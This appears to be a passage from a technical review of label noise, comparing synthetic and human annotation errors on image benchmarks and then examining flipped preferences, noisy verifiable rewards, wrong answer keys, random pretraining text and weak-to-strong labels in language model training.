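Label errors that depend on the image are not enough to make Co-teaching fail. It gained 17 points under Algan and Ulusoy's feature-dependent noise, and it beat standard training by 15 points in Ma and colleagues' PathMNIST test at 50% instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching more likely fails because the wrong labels are concentrated in one class.

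The results for DivideMix are less convincing. On the earlier benchmark, it scored 69.2% with 11% of the labels wrong, 15 points below standard training. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, it scored 92.6% with 40% of the human labels wrong. The networks and training sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something in the earlier benchmark's setup did not suit the method.

Co-teaching also fails in settings that look least like human labelling. Islam and colleagues compare their label probabilities with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture. The distance, where zero means identical, is 0.13 for light frost and 0.51 for the Gaussian noise in the table. They caution that CIFAR-10H does not measure how people would label badly damaged pictures.

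### Is synthetic noise too easy?

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct test, because their human and synthetic labels have the same transition matrix. The table compares the two kinds of labels for the "worst" CIFAR-10N label set. It includes Co-teaching+ (a later version of Co-teaching) and CAL (a method for noise that differs between groups of examples). Gains are in percentage points over standard training.

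| Method | Accuracy, synthetic errors | Accuracy, human errors | Gain, synthetic errors | Gain, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.7 | 77.7 | – | – |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 79.8 | +0.2 | +2.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 85.9 | 83.3 | −0.8 | +5.6 |
| CAL | 85.8 | 85.4 | −0.9 | +7.7 |
| DivideMix | 92.9 | 92.6 | +6.2 | +14.9 |

The synthetic errors were too easy. They also hid differences between the methods, as CAL ranked last of the five under synthetic errors but second under human ones. Standard training was 4.5 to 6.0 points less accurate with a single worker's labels than with matching synthetic errors, so the effect is not limited to the artificial "worst" set.

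For most methods, results on CIFAR-10N contradict both parts of the opposite claim, that real errors do less damage than synthetic ones and that robust methods therefore have less to gain when the errors are real. CIFAR-100N gives the claim slightly more support, because standard training scored only 1.2 points lower with human errors than with synthetic ones, and a few methods did marginally better with the human labels. But DivideMix still gained about 15 points with either kind of error.

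Errors that depend on the picture (instance-dependent noise) can do less damage than class flipping above its 50% limit, as in Oyen and colleagues' test at 60%. Ma and colleagues also found that they did slightly less damage than synthetic errors when models were trained to the last epoch. Real errors should also do little harm if they fall on pictures that a model would get wrong anyway, or if the "wrong" label describes something else in the picture.

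Errors from web searches may also be milder because some of the mislabeled images belong to none of the dataset's classes. If a search for the animal "jaguar" returns a photograph of a car and the dataset has no class for cars, the wrong label doesn't conflict with anything the model needs to learn. The same photograph would do more harm in a dataset that has a class for cars.

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) made it possible to study realistic errors at controlled rates. One of its two datasets has 50,000 training pictures in 100 everyday classes, and the other has about 8,000 pictures of 196 kinds of car. Noise rates range from zero to 80%. Wei and colleagues describe the design as replacing synthetic wrong labels with wrong labels from human annotation, and object that this may disturb the natural pattern of errors. Oyen and colleagues note that the pictures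 in web-labelled data can also differ from those in the original dataset. A change in accuracy may then come from the new pictures as well as from the wrong labels.

### The case for synthetic corruption

The main advantages of synthetic corruption are still that researchers know which examples are corrupted, can adjust the error rate, and can repeat the test. Researchers often cannot explain a failure on real data without the true labels, which is why Ma and colleagues stopped their analysis of Kaggle DR+. For Clothing1M, researchers can only estimate the error rate from a checked sample.

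CIFAR-10N has only a few fixed error rates. Repeated training runs on it show how much results vary between runs, but not how much they would change with a different set of human errors. Collecting more labels would cost money, although the base pay for CIFAR-10N was only about $450, at three cents per ten pictures.

Synthetic errors also serve as a control for real ones. Wei and colleagues had to generate synthetic labels with the same transition matrix as the real ones to separate the effect of the matrix from the effect of which examples were mislabeled.

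Some conclusions from synthetic tests have held up on real errors. Accuracy still falls as the error rate rises. On CIFAR-10N, standard training scored 92.9% with the original labels, 87.8% with the majority vote, about 85.5% with one worker's answers and 77.7% with the worst answers. Methods that combine several techniques have also remained the most accurate on some real data. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* introduces MentorMix, which had the best accuracy at every level of symmetric noise on CIFAR and improved on the previous best result for WebVision, a set of 2.4 million web images, by about three percentage points.

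The finding that networks learn clean patterns first holds less strongly for real annotation errors. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise wrong human labels more easily than synthetic ones, which leaves less time during training to detect the wrong labels by their loss.

Noise limits such as 90% for ten classes have not held for real annotation errors, because they assume that errors are spread evenly over the images in a class. Rankings of methods under symmetric noise also don't reliably predict their rankings on human labels, and FNBench found the same for federated training.

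Human errors provide little evidence about source weighting, because the LAP experiment on CIFAR-10N used artificial sources. A real annotator may be careless throughout or struggle with only a few classes. The comparisons with human labels also do not show how well Gaussian noise or chunk shuffling represents the poor images a faulty camera or scanner would produce.

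## Corrupted labels, rewards and text in language model training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of raw text. Later stages of training use people's preferences between answers, or an automatic check of whether an answer is right. Researchers have corrupted all of these training signals, mostly with operations similar to those used on images.

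| Training signal | Corruption | Closest operation on images |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two answers | swap the better and worse answer in a share of the pairs | symmetric flipping with two classes |
| Reward for a correct answer | decide the reward by a coin toss | random labels, redrawn at every step |
| Answer key | replace correct answers with wrong ones | labels that are all wrong |
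| Raw text | add sequences of random tokens | input replacement combined with random labels |
| Labels from a weaker model | none, because the weaker model makes its own errors | labels from imperfect classifiers |

### Flipped preferences

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or model has judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these pairs and then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

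Both methods give each answer a score. In DPO, the score rises as the answer becomes more probable than it was before this stage of training. The predicted probability that answer a is better than answer b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of a − score of b)))

If the data record answer a as better than answer b, the loss is L(a, b) = −log P(a beats b). Each pair is therefore a two-class example, and flipping the preference swaps the classes. As with class flipping, the recorded order is usually right as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%.

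Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. If w is the recorded winner and l the recorded loser, the new loss is:

[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)]/(1 − 2ε)

This is the two-class form of Patrini and colleagues' backward correction. To see why it works, let A be the ordinary loss for the true order and B the loss for the reverse. The record is right with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε, so the corrected loss averages:

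[(1 − ε)((1 − ε)A − εB) + ε((1 − ε)B − εA)]/(1 − 2ε) = A

The terms with B cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so on average, training on flipped data has the same objective as training on clean data.

The corrected loss on a single pair varies much more, however. Suppose a model gives the truly better answer a 90% chance of winning, which makes A about 0.11 and B about 2.30. At a flip rate of 40%, the corrected loss is −4.3 when the record is right and 6.7 when it is flipped. The average is still 0.11, but estimating it takes many more pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for a simplified class of models requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as clean training does. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

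The experimenters tested the correction on film reviews. A small language model, GPT-2 large, wrote four continuations for the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier decided which of any two was more positive. They flipped 40% of the preferences at random and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the average sentiment score of the trained models' reviews, where a score near 1 means clearly positive. For the second column, they first trained a reward model on the pairs.

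| Training | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean preferences | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss adds the two terms, (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w), instead of subtracting one from the other, which moves the model's predictions towards a tie. Suppose one answer is certainly better and 40% of the records are flipped. A model trained with the ordinary loss learns to give that answer a 60% chance of winning. With the conservative loss and ε = 0.4, it learns 52%, because the true order gets a total weight of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. This may explain why the conservative loss did worse than the ordinary one with DPO, although it helped in reward model training.

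The test suits the correction well because the method used the true flip rate, which developers do not normally have, and every pair had the same chance of being flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues also discarded pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores, the pairs people would be most likely to judge inconsistently. The advantage was smaller on human preferences from a dialogue dataset, where they assumed a flip rate of 10%. There, the corrected loss improved the win rate of Llama-2-7b, a larger model, by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

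### Rewards for checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question and a program checks each one against an answer key or a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the rewards

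If four of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A faulty checker can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the effect with a single number:

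J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In this model, training makes correct answers more likely if J is above zero and wrong answers more likely if J is below zero. Experiments with a small Qwen model on Python programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. A checker that reverses each verdict with probability ε has J = 1 − 2ε, which is also the divisor in the corrected preference loss. Rewards decided by a fair coin should neither help nor harm, because half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones earn a reward, so J = 0.

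Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a large exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about seven billion parameters, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues also reported gains of 24.1 points for rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points for rewarding any answer in the right format. These rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

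### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do or from the way the algorithm updates it. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability.

With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average unless clipping blocks one of them. Once the probability has risen by more than a set fraction of its starting value, typically 20%, clipping blocks further upward pushes but not downward ones. A token that starts at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, but one that starts at 85% never can, because its limit would be 102%. If that token's probability falls by more than 20%, clipping blocks further downward pushes, so the average push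 is upward. Tokens that were already very probable therefore tend to become more probable.

According to Shao and colleagues, training with uninformative rewards strengthens habits from pretraining that happen to be useful. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it does. The share of answers in this style rose from 65% to over 90% with uninformative rewards.

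Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that the model had already seen the test problems. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set. If the model had seen the test problems, random rewards could raise its score by making memorised solutions easier to retrieve. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same hypothesis.

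Wu and colleagues then trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the pretraining data. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed. These results are strong evidence that random rewards cannot generally replace correct ones, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused the whole gain on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in other ways. For instance, the new problems involve long calculations with decimal answers, which give a model less opportunity to benefit from a better style of reasoning.

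Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, substantially lowers the base model's accuracy before training. Much of the apparent improvement only returns the model to its score without the template. Consistent with this explanation, Shao's group reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that replacing Qwen's default prompt with an irrelevant one improved its MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

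Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and the memorisation explanations. They calculate an upper limit on the bias from clipping and conclude that the bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but they find that this alone does not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama family, where Wu and colleagues found little sign of memorised problems. Chen and colleagues instead explain the gains with a model of the scoring errors that random rewards introduce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises this explanation as based on the strength of the starting model.

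*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers further evidence that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and the prompt. The experimenters gave OLMo-2 sequences of random tokens instead of questions and rewarded its answers at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts after training on identical answers with random rewards.

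*Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, still treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. It also reports that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. The explanations can all be partly true, since a model may have memorised some problems and solve others better after a change of style.

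### What wrong answer keys do

The evidence is weaker for the claim that wrong answers are nearly as useful as correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the "incorrect" answers that Shao and colleagues had used. Eight of 20 randomly chosen examples were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had marked an equivalent form as wrong. A full check with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

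This contamination matters because even a minority of correct keys can change the direction of training. Suppose that whenever the key is wrong, one in ten of the model's wrong answers matches it. If 16.4% of the keys are correct, the checker accepts about 16% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones, so J is slightly positive. If none are correct, it accepts no correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is negative. This calculation is rough because it averages over questions.

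Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned set of wrong answers. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, 10.0% lower on AIME problems and 8.5% lower on problems from AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It was still more accurate than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1% less accurate when they had several. Training on wrong answers apparently taught the model the expected format but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

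The damage grew with the noise rate, from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. With half of the answers wrong, five newer algorithms still stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO on clean data. One of them corrects rewards for known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates. Like the corrected preference loss, it assumes that errors occur at random, but a wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time the question appears.

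Replacing the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did much more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' result for random rewards, because a coin toss rewards about half of all answers, including about half of the correct ones, while a random number almost never matches what the model writes. Most groups therefore earn no reward, and the model learns nothing from them. When one answer in a group of 16 matches by accident, its advantage is 3.9, more than twice that of each correct answer in the earlier example. The model may therefore learn mainly from accidental matches, although Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

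They also tested real errors in a task where the model turns a question into a database query. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set, and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, so the harm extends to large models. The reward correction again brought no consistent improvement.

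### Random text in pretraining

Random tokens in raw text do surprisingly little damage. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on eight billion tokens of web text. They added random sequences that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, to imitate the gibberish that web crawlers collect from broken pages. The next-token loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%.

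Some of that small increase occurs because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given noisy data trained on less clean text. When Ru and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of clean text, the difference was even smaller.

Their explanation resembles the one for images of pure noise. A string of random tokens never begins like a real sentence, so a model can learn to treat the two separately, and its predictions for gibberish hardly affect its predictions for normal text. The same reasoning would explain why a model can learn English and French together.

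Memorisation is also less of a danger here than in the experiments on random image labels. With 5% noise, the data contain about 400 million random tokens. Recording them takes up to 15.6 bits each, or over six billion bits in total, whereas the model's 124 million parameters, at 32 bits each, hold only about four billion. Consistent with this, the loss on the random text fell very slowly during training.

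Ru and colleagues measured the effect on other tasks by keeping the language models fixed and training classifiers on their internal features. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on four text classification tasks.

| Noise in the pretraining data | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| 1%, spread over all tokens | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| 5%, spread over all tokens | 71.1 | 70.9 |
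| 20%, spread over all tokens | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 5%, concentrated on some tokens | 69.8 | 71.1 |

Ru and colleagues warn that noise can reduce accuracy on such tasks by 1.5%, but this figure comes from the last row, and the drop appears only with the linear classifier. For that row's model, they drew the noise's token numbers from a normal distribution, so about 95% of the noise came from 2,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Noise spread over the whole vocabulary had no clear effect, even at 20%.

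The model with concentrated noise had a lower next-token loss on clean text than the model with 5% spread noise, but its features were worse for the linear classifier. The loss therefore does not fully measure the damage. The features may be worse because concentrated noise repeatedly places the same real words in meaningless contexts, which could distort what the model learns about them.

These results apply only to meaningless text and to models that are small by current standards. Shuffling the words of real sentences leaves their vocabulary intact. Deliberate poisoning works with very few documents because each one trains the model to give the same response.

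### Labels from a weaker model

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. The label errors come from the weaker model's mistakes rather than from a random rule. Whether the stronger model learns these errors depends on whether it can predict them from the question.

Suppose a weak model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. If the 300 errors fall at random, most of the labels for every kind of question are still correct. A strong model trained on these labels can learn the most frequent label for each kind and then answer almost every new question correctly. But if the 300 errors are instead all the questions with a double negative, the strong model can learn this pattern as easily as any other, in which case it also scores 70%.

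Knowledge from pretraining gives the strong model some protection. It may already tend to answer double negatives correctly, and brief training may teach it the task without overriding that tendency. Longer training gives it more opportunity to copy the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels, which supports stopping early.

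The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student model outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the student copies its teacher perfectly, the guaranteed improvement is zero. The teacher's quality remains one of the main limits on the student's performance.

Zhu and Kang's experiment shows how easily a model can learn predictable errors. Their wrong answers came from the same Qwen model they then trained, so it already tended to make these mistakes. During training, it earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Yet random answers lowered its accuracy much more than its own errors did, the opposite of what the yes-or-no example suggests. Random errors are harmless in that example because correct labels outnumber them, which can't happen when every answer in the key is a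 random number.

### Where methods for images stop working

The methods for noisy image labels rely on a fixed list of classes. A transition matrix for ten classes has 100 entries, but a mathematics problem can have any number of wrong answers, and an answer that is wrong for one problem can be right for another. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore describes transition matrices as unsuitable for rewards based on an answer key. Loss correction does carry over directly to preferences, because they have only two possible orders.

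Small-loss selection has a different problem because, as the same paper notes, examples with a small loss are not necessarily the useful ones in this kind of training. If a model already solves a problem every time, its answers all earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero. If the answer key contains an error that the model also tends to make, agreement between them is a sign of a shared mistake.

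The image networks in most of the tests above start from random parameters, whereas a language model begins with extensive knowledge, and its score can rise when training changes only the format or style of its output. An experimenter who finds that a method improves a model despite corrupted rewards therefore needs to know how much the model would have improved with rewards that contain no information. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running this control and testing several families of models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the control would account for 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained with true rewards.
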